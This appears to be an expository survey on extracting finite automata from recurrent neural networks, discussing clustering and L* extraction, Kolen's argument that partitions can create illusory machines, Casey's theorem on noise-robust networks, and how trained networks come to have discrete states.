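Large experiments on extraction have mostly measured accuracy. In the comparative study, Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network, with similar numbers of parameters, on each Tomita language until the networks made no errors on the training set. They then extracted automata from all the networks with the same method, k-means, using ten random initializations and every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions for each pairing of network type and language.

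On the simpler languages, every kind of network eventually yielded automata with accuracy at or near 100%. On the two counting languages, correct automata came only from second-order networks, in which inputs and hidden activations multiply each other, and from a close approximation of them. None came from LSTM or GRU networks, two popular designs that use gates to control their memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of these networks may not form clusters that k-means can separate by distance, which would mean the extraction method was at fault. But they scored the automata against the language rather than the networks, so it remains unclear whether the networks had learned the language imperfectly or the extraction had lost what they learned.

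The study also counted how often an extracted automaton was exactly right. For the language made up of repetitions of "10", automata from Elman networks, the simplest kind, had nearly 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were exactly right. That language has at most one string of each length, which may be why a wrong automaton loses so little accuracy.

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) compared k-means and self-organizing maps with L*, using the network as teacher for L*, on 3,600 networks. For well-trained networks on the Tomita languages, accuracy was similar, but L* sometimes produced far larger automata. The language with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs four states. The largest L* automaton for it had more than 200, while those from the clustering methods mostly had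 fewer than 10. When Dave and colleagues stopped training early, at about 85% accuracy, the L* automata were less stable, and for some networks L* produced no valid automaton. They conclude that clustering is the better approach.

That conclusion seems right for learning a grammar, but it does not follow for explaining a network. Dave and colleagues used clustering to extract five automata of increasing size from each network and kept the one that did best on the task. A network with 85% accuracy makes many errors, and an automaton that reproduced them all might well need hundreds of states. Clustering cannot return more states than there are clusters, so the small and stable automata are partly a product of the method. The large L* automata might faithfully describe networks with irregular behavior, or they might result from a search that ended too soon. Fidelity scores would help distinguish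 these cases.

Consistency is open to a similar objection. A method that always returned the one-state machine that rejects every input would be perfectly consistent, and its output would be easy to understand.

### Same answers, different states

Even perfect fidelity shows only that a machine's outputs match the network's. Two machines can accept the same strings while dividing the network's states very differently, as the toy parity network shows. Boundaries at 0 and 0.94 give three cells: Odd (below 0), Even A (0 to 0.94) and Even B (above 0.94). Grid search starts at 0.2, in Even A. From there, an input of 0 leads to 0.6, still in Even A, and an input of 1 leads to −0.6, in Odd. From −0.6, an input of 0 leads to −0.8, still in Odd, and an input of 1 leads to 0.8, back in Even A. With no new cells to explore, the search ends with a correct two-state parity machine that has no state for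 Even B.

But the network's hidden state moves closer to 1 or −1 with every symbol, and after four symbols its absolute value exceeds 0.94. From then on, whenever the number of 1s is even, the network is in Even B and the machine is in Even A. They give the same output for every string, but at each length of four or more, they end in the same cell for only half of the strings.

Without the boundary at 0.94, the same machine also agrees with the network on every cell. Agreement of states is therefore a stricter test than agreement of outputs, but the score depends on the partition as well as the machine. Interchange-intervention accuracy, which researchers measure by swapping activations between inputs, similarly depends on how they translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Comparing minimized machines does not distinguish between partitions, because every correct machine has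 the same minimal form, whatever partition produced it.

### Testing for states through behaviour

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues test for states without partitioning the activations. They assume that a known automaton determines which sequences are valid, such as sequences of legal moves in a game. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each symbol a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

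The usual test checks only whether the model's top prediction for the next symbol is valid. Vafa and colleagues' counterexample is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Every column with room left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random and ignores the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards often allow the same next moves, and only a longer continuation reveals the difference. Their own measures therefore use longer continuations:

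- **Compression precision** tests whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. Take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one of them, and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure.
- **Distinction recall** tests whether the model separates histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the shortest continuations valid after one history but not the other that the model also accepts after only the first.
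- **Distinction precision** runs the comparison the other way. It is the share of the continuations by which the model separates the two histories that really do separate their states.

The main experiment used directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello.

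| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan models predicted a legal next turn almost every time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The activations contained the location even in models that often treated two routes to the same state differently. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour depends consistently on the state.

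The scores had practical consequences. When random detours replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced 50% of turns, so poor compression does not always make a model fragile. The Othello model trained on synthetic games scored nearly perfectly on all three measures, so a trained transformer can pass.

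Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models from 2023 and 2024 logic puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Compression precision for the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

The analyst chooses the threshold for accepting a continuation, and the scores depend on that choice. Lowering it from 10% to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression precision from 0.16 to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11, because a model that accepts almost every continuation treats different histories alike as well as equivalent ones. At one in ten thousand, the model did well on all three measures, with 0.79 for compression precision, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. But no threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried gave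 any Manhattan model near-perfect scores on all three, so their finding that the models' maps were flawed holds across those thresholds, although the measured size of the flaw varies. The scores also depend on the length of the continuations. With continuations of one symbol, the random-walk model's compression precision was 1.00. Sampling can also miss mismatches that a deliberate search for counterexamples might find, so the compression scores are upper bounds.

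These measures compare a model with the true automaton, so they are closer to accuracy than to fidelity. But the definitions would work equally well with an extracted machine in place of the true automaton. An analyst could take pairs of histories that the machine puts in the same state and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. That would test the machine's states against the network's behaviour but not its activations, because a network can represent two equivalent histories with very different vectors and still accept the same continuations after both.

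## The argument that the partition creates the machine

In the toy parity network, an analyst who draws a bad boundary can correct it. Kolen argued in 1993 that this is impossible for some recurrent networks, and that extraction methods applied to them return "illusory" finite machines. He made two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that nearby hidden states drift apart in some networks, so the extracted machine looks random although the network is deterministic. The second, which he worked out with Jordan Pollack, is that how an observer records a system can change both the number of states and the kind of machine needed to describe it.

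### Nearby states that drift apart

Kolen starts from the definition behind equivalent histories and adds that, in some systems, the distance between two nearby states grows exponentially while both stay within a bounded region called an attractor. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the marks of chaos. Even a very small cell then contains states that will later be far apart. If they end up on different sides of an output boundary, then by that definition they were never the same state, and an analyst who put them in one cell will see that cell lead to different futures under the same inputs.

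To demonstrate this, Kolen built a network with three hidden units and no input. Its output is A when the activation of the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started 1,000 copies of the network from hidden states within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all the copies gave B. At step 7 they straddled the output boundary for the first time. At step 10 they all gave A, but at steps 17, 25 and 50 both outputs occurred. By step 50 the copies had spread over the whole attractor.

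Smaller cells only postpone the split. If distances double at every step, states in a cell a thousand times narrower stay together for about ten more steps. No finite partition can remove the problem. A deterministic machine with k states and no input must return to an earlier state within k steps and then repeat the same cycle, so it cannot reproduce an output sequence that never settles into a cycle. Kolen adds that it is probably intractable to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

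Drifting apart does not by itself rule out an exact finite machine. Suppose the toy parity network had a second hidden number, x, that did not affect the output, and that the network doubled x at every step and kept only the fractional part. Two hidden states with slightly different values of x would drift apart exponentially. Yet the single boundary at h = 0 would still satisfy closure, and the two-state parity machine would still be exact. An analyst who also cut x into cells would find conflicting transitions. The apparent randomness is an artifact in both this network and Kolen's, but a better partition can remove it only in the parity network.

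The same failure can occur in a network that reads symbols, even without chaos. For example, a hidden state h might start at 1, halve on every a and double on every b, so that it returns to 1 when the a's are followed by an equal number of b's. After ten a's, h is 1/1,024, and after eleven it is 1/2,048. A cell from 0 to 0.001 contains both values. Ten b's bring the first back to 1 but the second only to 1/2, so the two histories are not equivalent. A finer partition does not help, because h can take infinitely many such values and some of them must share a cell if there are finitely many cells.

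Trained networks can count in a similar way. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks whose activations approach one point as the network reads a's and move away from another as it reads b's. They compare this to winding and unwinding a spring. They accept Kolen's conclusion that no finite partition captures such a network, but add that noise limits how far it can count, because small fluctuations make errors more likely as the strings get longer. They treat these networks as they would an ordinary computer, which is strictly a finite machine but is more usefully described as an unlimited one with practical limits.

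### Three ways to cut one map

A system with a single number is enough to show what changes with the partition and what does not. The doubling map takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point.

With a single boundary at 1/2, the record has a 0 each time x is below the boundary and a 1 each time x is above it. The record is then the binary expansion of the starting number, so any sequence of 0s and 1s can occur. A one-state machine that can produce either symbol at every step describes the possible records exactly.

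In one of his illustrations, Kolen draws the boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3 instead, which gives three cells, here called A, B and C. Doubling stretches A over the range from 0 to 2/3, so A leads to A or B. It stretches B over the range from 2/3 to 4/3, which covers C and A after dropping the whole-number part, so B leads to C or A. C leads to B or C. The pairs AC, BB and CA never occur. The machine needs three states because each cell has a different pair of possible successors.

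A single boundary at 1/4 also gives a three-state machine. Write a for a number below the boundary and b for a number above it. A number is below 1/4 when its first two binary digits are both 0. If the record begins with ab, the first two digits are 00 and the third is 1, because a third digit of 0 would make the second symbol another a. The third symbol can be a only if the third digit is 0, so aba never occurs, and a machine has to remember whether it has just produced ab.

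| Boundaries | States | Shortest strings that never occur | Growth in the number of possible strings with each added symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | none | 2 times |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | AC, BB, CA | 2 times |
| 1/4 | 3 | aba | about 1.75 times |

The map is the same throughout, so the change from one state to three comes from the boundaries. The first two partitions have the same growth rate, and their records contain the same information. When the letters are translated to binary digits, A becomes 0 and C becomes 1, while B becomes 0 if the next letter is C and 1 if it is A.

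The boundary at 1/4 loses information that no translation can recover. Starting from 1/3, the map alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Starting from 3/7, it cycles through 3/7, 6/7 and 5/7. All five numbers are above 1/4, so both records are endless strings of b's. An analyst who looked only at the number of states could not tell this partition from the one with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3.

Mathematicians call a partition generating if the full sequence of cells identifies the starting point, with negligible exceptions. The first two partitions are generating, but the third is not. This property is different from closure. With the boundary at 1/2, the full sequence identifies x, but the current cell gives no information about the next one. With 1,024 equal cells, the current cell fixes the first ten binary digits, but it can still be followed by either of two cells.

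### Misplaced boundaries

People who measure chaotic signals, such as the temperature in a turbulent flow, often turn them into symbols by choosing a convenient threshold. In *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) examined what happens when the threshold is misplaced. Their main example is the tent map, which takes x to 2x up to 1/2 and to 2(1 − x) above it. A boundary at 1/2 is generating, and the number of possible strings doubles with each added symbol. The logarithm of this growth factor is the topological entropy, a standard measure of how chaotic a system is.

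Bollt and colleagues tried 1,024 positions for the boundary and estimated the entropy at each by counting distinct strings of up to 18 symbols. They confirmed the result with an exact calculation. The entropy is zero at either end of the range, because only one symbol ever occurs there. It goes up and down as the boundary moves from the middle to either end, rather than falling steadily.

The reason is that strings can disappear and come back. Write a below the boundary and b above it.

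- With the boundary at 0.375, the sequence 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 reads abbba.
- With the boundary at 0.3125, the same sequence reads bbbba, and no starting point gives abbba.
- With the boundary at 0.25, abbba returns by another route, for instance through 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08.

An analyst who moves the boundary in small steps to increase the entropy may therefore stop at a local peak and miss the right position. Bollt and colleagues found the same irregular pattern in the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, and in measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. The longer *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001) adds that many different trajectories can share one record. In the tent map, for example, 0.45 and 0.55 both go to 0.9. If the boundary is at 0.375, both also start with b, so their records are identical.

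Generating partitions are hard to find. For the Hénon map, mathematicians conjecture that the correct boundary is a complicated zigzag curve, which a straight threshold cannot follow. Kennel and Buhl developed a way to estimate good partitions from measurements because the ad hoc ones in common use are often unsatisfactory (*Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, 2003). Rubido, Grebogi and Baptista still described finding the correct encoding for a generic system as complicated (*Entropy-based generating Markov partitions for complex systems*, 2018).

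This literature supports Kolen's worry about extraction. A grid has no particular relation to a network's dynamics, and k-means places its boundaries by distance alone, so there is little reason to expect either to produce a generating partition of a chaotic network.

### A rotating point and two grammars

So far the partition has changed how many states a machine needs. Kolen and Pollack call this number a system's complexion and distinguish it from the system's complexity class, which depends on the kind of memory a machine needs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that physical objects can be interpreted as running almost any program, but Kolen and Pollack point out that neither considered complexity classes.

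The linguist Noam Chomsky defined these classes. A finite automaton recognizes the regular languages. A finite automaton with a stack, a memory from which it can remove only the most recently added item, recognizes the context-free languages. One example is a^n b^n, the set of strings with n a's followed by n b's. The machine adds an item for every a and removes one for every b. It cannot then check for n c's as well, because removing the items leaves it with no record of n. The language a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive, which means a machine can recognize it using a working tape whose length is at most proportional to the length of the input.

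Kolen and Pollack's example is a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. Suppose the point starts at 0°, moves 50° between observations, and counts as in the right half from 0° up to 180°. The record begins rrrrllllrrrllll. Every run has three or four symbols because three or four observations fit into half a turn.

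In this argument, a sentence is a run of r's followed by a run of l's. At any one speed, the point produces at most three different sentences, and the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one. Slower points produce longer runs. Together, the sentences from all speeds are the strings r^n l^m in which n and m differ by at most one. This language is not regular, for the same reason that a^n b^n is not, but a machine with a stack can recognize it.

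The observer then divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. The point that moves 50° at a time now gives a record that begins rrrcclll. Collecting sentences from all speeds gives the strings r^n c^m l^k in which no two of n, m and k differ by more than one. Kolen and Pollack say that this language cannot be context-free because it is a finite union of context-sensitive languages, but such a union can be context-free. For example, the strings of a's of prime length and the strings of a's of non-prime length are both context-sensitive languages, and neither is context-free. Their union is the set of all strings of a's, which is regular and therefore context-free.

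The conclusion is still right, and the pumping lemma for context-free languages proves it. By this lemma, every context-free language has some length p such that any string in the language with at least p symbols contains two pieces, not both empty, within a stretch of at most p symbols. Repeating both pieces the same number of times gives a string that is also in the language.

In the string r^p c^p l^p, a stretch of p symbols cannot include both an r and an l, because p c's lie between them. So at least one letter occurs in neither piece, and its count stays at p however often we repeat them. If each piece occurs three times instead of once, some other letter gains at least two occurrences, bringing its count to at least p + 2. The counts now differ by more than one, so the new string is outside the language. The language is therefore not context-free.

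Kolen and Pollack conclude that complexity class cannot be an intrinsic property of a physical system in the way that mass is. They anticipate the objection that the point's angle and speed together amount to a stack. They answer that a real stack lets a machine add and remove symbols in any order, which the rotating point cannot do.

### Regions, sentences and clocks

The unlimited counting in this example comes from a population of rotating points. A single point at constant speed produces at most three sentences, and every finite set of strings is regular. The set of sentences is still finite with three regions, so its complexity class does not change for any one of these points.

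Kolen and Pollack answer this objection with a single deterministic system, in which a slow chaotic process varies the speed of one rotating point. They plotted the lengths of successive runs, some of them hundreds of symbols long, and the points lay along a diagonal, as they would for r^n l^n. This answers the objection only if the speed can get arbitrarily close to zero, because a minimum speed above zero would limit the length of runs and make the set of sentences finite again. The plot cannot show whether there is such a minimum, because it covers only finitely many runs.

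The complexity class also depends on how the observer divides the record into sentences, as Kolen and Pollack point out. If each sentence has three runs (r's, then l's, then r's again), two regions are enough to give a language that is not context-free. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young, whose work on chaotic systems influenced the argument, used a convention that gives a simpler language. They counted every part of a valid string as valid. Under that rule, any number of r's followed by any number of l's is valid (rrlllll, for example, is part of rrrrrlllll), so the language is regular. Because the same two regions can give a language in any of three classes, the example is not evidence about partitions in particular.

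The observer's clock also matters. Jacobsson reports that Peter Tiňo, whose stochastic machines kept conflicting transitions, objected that Kolen divides time into steps as well as space into regions. Without a clock, an observer who writes a symbol only when the point enters a new region will record rlrlrl with two regions and rclrcl with three. Finite automata with two and three states can produce these records, however fast the point moves. The numbers n and m count the clock ticks in part of a turn, so they are undefined without the clock.

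Jacobsson mentions the objection in a footnote and replies that the underlying problem remains, since different ways of dividing a continuous space can still give different results. The doubling map supports him, because its steps are part of the map and changing only the partition boundaries changes the machine from one state to three. But both machines are finite, so the example supports only the claim about the number of states, not the one about complexity classes.

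### How far the argument reaches

The rotating point and Kolen's three-unit network both run without input, which gives an observer a lot of freedom in how to describe them. An observer has much less freedom with a network that recognizes strings, because its inputs are already discrete, it takes one step per symbol, and the task determines where each string begins and ends. Once the analyst has fixed the output threshold, the set of strings that the network accepts does not depend on any partition of its hidden states. If the network accepts exactly the strings a^n b^n, the language is context-free under any partition, although the partition can cause an extraction method to misreport it.

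Such a misreport may be detectable. Jacobsson reports that Blair and Pollack proposed in 1997 that an analyst should keep refining the grid and treat unlimited growth in the number of states as a sign that the network's language is not regular. The growth would have to persist after minimization, since a finer grid adds states even for the toy parity network, whose language is regular.

Kolen thought his objection did not apply to networks without recurrence. He wrote that clustering works there because each layer preserves neighbourhoods. Not every layer does, since a ReLU unit maps all negative values to zero. But a fixed number of ordinary layers can stretch a small region only by a limited factor, whereas a recurrent network can keep stretching it for as long as the sequence continues.

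Kolen also had no objection to extraction as a way of designing automata. If an engineer discards the network once the automaton is finished, it does not matter how the network worked. He compared this use of training to linear programming methods that reach a solution at the edge of a region by moving through its interior.

He was much more critical of discrete descriptions as explanations of a network. He wrote that information-processing concepts "do not make any sense" for systems with continuous states or continuous time, and that researchers should study recurrent networks as dynamical systems. This goes too far, because the toy parity network has continuous hidden states and the two-state machine describes its behaviour exactly.

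Jacobsson considers the critique justified and says it strikes "at the very heart" of rule extraction, but he does not think researchers should give up the method. Other ways of analysing networks can also produce ambiguous results, and he values Kolen's examples because they expose a limitation that users need to know about. He adds that real applications involve finite domains, where a finite-state description is always possible, though not necessarily the smallest. He would ask how well an extracted machine approximates the network rather than whether it belongs to the right complexity class.

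When an extracted machine makes errors, an analyst may not be able to tell from its fidelity score whether the partition was poor or no finite automaton could recognize the network's language. Jacobsson calls this an open issue. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that extraction can succeed in principle if a network robustly models a finite automaton, but an analyst with an unfamiliar network does not know in advance whether it does.

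## When a network does have discrete states

In some networks, the hidden states fall into groups that almost any sensible partition will find. Other networks have no such groups, so every boundary an analyst draws cuts through states the network uses. Two networks with one hidden unit each are enough to show the difference.

### A latch and an averager

The latch updates its hidden state by h' = tanh(2h + 4x), where the input x is −1, 0 or 1 and tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. If h starts at 0, an input of 1 takes it to 0.999. When only zeros follow, h drops to 0.964, then to 0.959, and settles just above 0.957. An input of −1 then sends it to about −0.97, and further zeros bring it towards −0.957. After its first nonzero input, the latch never has a hidden state between −0.957 and 0.957. Every threshold in that gap gives the same two-state machine, whose state records the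 last nonzero input.

The averager follows the rule h' = 0.9h + 0.1x, where x is −1 or 1. Its hidden state is a running average that gives recent inputs more weight, and suitable inputs bring it as close as we like to any value between −1 and 1. Every threshold in that range therefore has occupied states arbitrarily close to it on both sides, and closure fails for every such threshold. With the threshold at 0, for example, 0.05 and 0.5 are both positive, but an input of −1 makes the first negative (−0.055) and leaves the second positive (0.35).

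The same contrast appears when an analyst divides the range into equal cells. With 20 cells, the latch occupies two and the averager occupies all 20. With 100 cells, the latch occupies six, which minimization merges back into two, and the averager occupies all 100. An analyst can still impose a distinction on the latch, for instance by splitting its positive states with a threshold at 0.98, but the gap around zero comes from the weights.

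### Casey's theorem

Kolen objected that extraction can return finite machines that the network does not contain. The strongest reply is a theorem about networks that tolerate noise. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. The theorem requires the network to answer correctly for every string, however long, even when noise shifts the hidden state by up to some fixed amount ε at every step.

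Under that condition, each state of the minimal automaton has its own region of hidden states that doesn't overlap with the others. Each region has a nonempty interior, so it contains a small ball of hidden states. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on recurrent networks, we can define the region for a state as all the points from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from that state. Once the output threshold is fixed, this definition determines the regions without any further choices by the analyst.

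The argument starts by defining a set of hidden states for each state q of the minimal automaton. This set contains every hidden state the network could be in after a string that leads to q, under any allowed noise.

1. *The regions cannot overlap.* Suppose one hidden state belonged to the regions of two different automaton states. Some continuation gets different answers from those two states. But from the shared hidden state, under the same further noise, the network can only end up in one place, so it would be wrong after one of the two histories.
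2. *The regions have thickness.* Noise in the last step could have moved the network anywhere within ε, so each region that the network enters by reading a symbol contains a ball of radius ε.
3. *Closure holds.* A symbol takes every point in the region for q into the region for the automaton's next state, because the regions include everything the network can reach.

Thickness also limits the number of states. With one hidden unit between −1 and 1 and noise of up to 0.05, the possible values span 2.1. Each region is at least 0.1 long, so at most 21 fit. With two units and the same noise in each, the limit is 441. A language such as a^n b^n has infinitely many classes of equivalent histories, so no network with a bounded state space can recognize it robustly. Casey's original proof of this corollary was technically incorrect, and *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) repaired it.

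If the automaton stays in one state whenever it reads a certain symbol, repeating that symbol keeps the network inside one region, and Casey proved that this region must contain an attractor. In the latch, an input of 0 leaves both states unchanged, and the attractors are the points near 0.957 and −0.957. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks with two or three recurrent units. Each loop in the automaton corresponded to a single attracting point, and a cycle of five states corresponded to an orbit that repeated every five steps. To find the regions, they covered the state space with a fine lattice of points and grouped these by their future outputs rather than by nearness. The regions were connected and simple in shape, which gives some support to clustering methods that assume they are.

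The noise condition matters because, as Tiňo and colleagues point out, a network can mimic an automaton exactly and still have regions without thickness. Each region is the overlap of infinitely many conditions, one for every possible string, so a hidden state arbitrarily close to a correct one may lead to a wrong answer.

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* cites Casey's theorem against Kolen and Pollack's criticism. The theorem does answer the claim that extracted states are always artifacts, but it helps little with an unfamiliar network. It assumes the network is robust on all strings, which nobody can establish by testing, and Jacobsson notes that it gives no reliable way to recognize what class of language an unknown network has learned. It also guarantees that the grid method will succeed at a fine enough resolution but doesn't specify that resolution, which depends on the size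 of regions the analyst has yet to find.

### What noise allows a network to remember

Casey assumed that noise is bounded and that the network never makes errors. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, allowed some errors and proved that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce a network's computational power to that of a finite automaton. Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2003), in *On probabilistic analog automata*, extended this result to a much wider class of noisy machines.

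How much of that power remains under noise depends on the noise's distribution. If the noise has a small enough upper bound, networks can still recognize every regular language. Gaussian noise has no upper bound, because very large disturbances are rare but possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under such noise a network can recognize a language only if, apart from finitely many short strings, membership depends only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r. The language of strings that end with 0 meets this condition, but parity and the language of strings that begin with 0 do not.

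The proof relies on the network losing some information about its past at every step. Whatever the hidden state was before a step, at least a fixed share c of the probability after it is distributed in the same way. After r further symbols, the chances of acceptance for two different pasts can therefore differ by at most (1 − c)^r. If the network must accept strings in the language at least 90% of the time and other strings at most 10% of the time, these chances must differ by at least 0.8. That becomes impossible after 23 symbols if c is 0.01, but only after more than 200 million if c is one in a billion.

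The latch shows why the second case matters in practice. It has to remember the last nonzero input through any number of zeros, so Gaussian noise will eventually make it fail. But if the noise in the unit's input has a standard deviation of 0.1, flipping the latch in one step takes a disturbance of 19 standard deviations. Noise bounded by 0.5 can never flip it, because |h| never falls below about 0.8. For strings of any practical length, the latch has two states under either kind of noise.

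### Closure when steps are random

When steps are random, strong lumpability replaces closure. It requires all states in a cell to have the same probability of moving to any given cell. Deterministic closure is the special case in which these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A single cell covering the whole state space always satisfies both conditions, so they mean little unless the output is also constant within each cell.

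Suppose coin flips choose the averager's inputs and an analyst cuts at zero. The chance of turning negative at the next step is one half from 0.05 and zero from 0.5, so lumpability fails badly. Strictly speaking, lumpability also fails for the latch under Gaussian noise, because a flip is more likely from 0.958 than from 0.999, but both chances are far too small to matter. For real networks, it seems more useful to ask how much the probabilities vary within a cell than whether they are exactly equal.

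In "Software in the natural world", Rosas and colleagues propose a related property called computational closure. It is defined using two machines, one that describes the full system and one that describes only the record of cells. Each state of a machine is a class of pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. The coarse description is computationally closed if merging states of the first machine produces the second.

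Under coin-flip inputs, the sign of the latch's hidden state passes this test. All positive values merge into one state and all negative values into another, and once the current sign is known, earlier signs don't help predict the next one. The averager fails the test. Its hidden state can reach 0.05 from −0.056 on an input of 1, or from 0.167 on an input of −1, and the full system has the same future in both cases. But someone who sees only the signs would give a one-half chance of turning negative again after a fresh crossing from below, and a lower chance after a long positive run. No merging of the full system's states can separate the two histories, because the full system is in the same state after both.

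### Counting states at finer resolutions

*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) gives a test for discrete states in an unfamiliar network that does not assume the answer, because it derives the cell boundaries from the network's own dynamics. The method starts with two cells, the hidden states that the network accepts and those it rejects. Wherever closure fails, it splits the cell by where its points go next, then repeats this with the new cells. Blair and Pollack prove that if the process reaches a deterministic machine, it stops there and the machine models the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the machines keep growing.

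With a positive hidden state counting as "accept", the process stops immediately with two states for the latch but never stops for the averager. The averager's boundary at 0 requires boundaries at 1/9 and −1/9, because one more input can move those points to 0. These require further boundaries at ±1/81 and ±19/81, and the denominators keep increasing through the powers of 9.

Blair and Pollack's networks had two hidden units and 17 adjustable parameters, and each learned one of Tomita's seven small training sets. To run the process on a computer, Blair and Pollack had to replace the continuous state space with a lattice of points. The process always ends on a lattice, so they ran it at two resolutions and compared the largest machines.

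| Training set and time of test | States, 200 × 200 points | States, 500 × 500 points | Tomita's smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks appeared to have a non-regular language when they first fitted their data, even though a machine with three to five states would have fitted it too. Two of the five later became regular, but the other three had not after 10,000 epochs.

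Blair and Pollack traced the change in the fourth network to a single epoch. After epoch 371, the finer lattice gave a machine with 2,564 states. One epoch later, when the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004, the process ended after three steps with the correct four-state machine. The network already classified all its training strings correctly before the change, so its training score could not have revealed the change. I think this is the best evidence in the early literature that having discrete states is a property of the weights and not of the method, since the method was the same before and after.

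Visible clusters were a poor guide to whether a network had discrete states. The fifth network's hidden states looked like scattered points, yet the process produced a machine with seven states at the finer resolution. The coarser lattice had given 21 states, so a lattice that is too coarse can also make the count too high.

Blair and Pollack stress that the comparison is evidence, not proof. Comparing two resolutions cannot rule out growth that begins at a third resolution, or a very large finite machine whose size would level off later. The method also scales badly with the number of units, since a lattice with 200 points per unit has 40,000 points for two units and 200^100 for a hundred.

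Networks that count, such as those trained on a^n b^n, are the clearest case in which the number of states should never level off, because no finite automaton can recognise that language exactly. Wiles and colleagues note that an automaton with 22 states could accept exactly the strings with n from 0 to 10. If a network trained on those strings also handles n = 11 and n = 12, it does something that automaton cannot, so testing on longer strings is a simple behavioural test.

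Noise turns such a counter into an approximately finite machine. In the previous section's network, which halves h on every a and doubles it on every b, h is 0.0078 after seven a's and 0.0039 after eight. Noise of up to 0.001 leaves those two values distinguishable but can make eight a's indistinguishable from nine. Distinguishing each further count requires halving the noise. A finite machine extracted from this network would therefore depend on the noise level and the longest string tested, but the rule "halve on a, double on b" would not.

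### How networks come to have discrete states

Ordinary training can produce discrete states even when it isn't designed to. Van Rossem and Saxe followed a network with 100 hidden units as it learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. At first, the network gave each training string its own hidden state, so the extracted automaton was a complete tree. Around the time the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton became finite. At that point the error fell for all string lengths at once, including strings of 10,000 symbols.

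Their explanation is that merging is sometimes the quickest way to reduce the error. Suppose two histories should get the same output and the network is right about only one of them. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state, moving the second hidden state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. In a simplified model of two nearby hidden states, van Rossem and Saxe derive two conditions for a complete merger. Every continuation in the training data must have the same target output after both histories, and

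N · G^(n − m) > C.

Here N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter history, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which the network's update shrinks distances at the start of training, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. Merging is therefore more likely with more data, smaller initial weights, and longer histories.

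The experiments fit this well. In each of the 103,460 pairs of histories that merged, the two histories had identical future outputs. Histories below a certain length did not merge, which helps explain the redundant states in the finished automaton. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100%. Networks that didn't meet these conditions fitted the training data equally well but kept the tree. The model leaves out noise and regularization (a common penalty on large weights), so it describes just one of the routes to discrete states.

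The same network also had few states before training, when its outputs were random, so a small number of states is not in itself evidence of learning. Merrill and Tsilivis add that continuing to train after accuracy stops improving makes an automaton easier to extract and simplifies its states.

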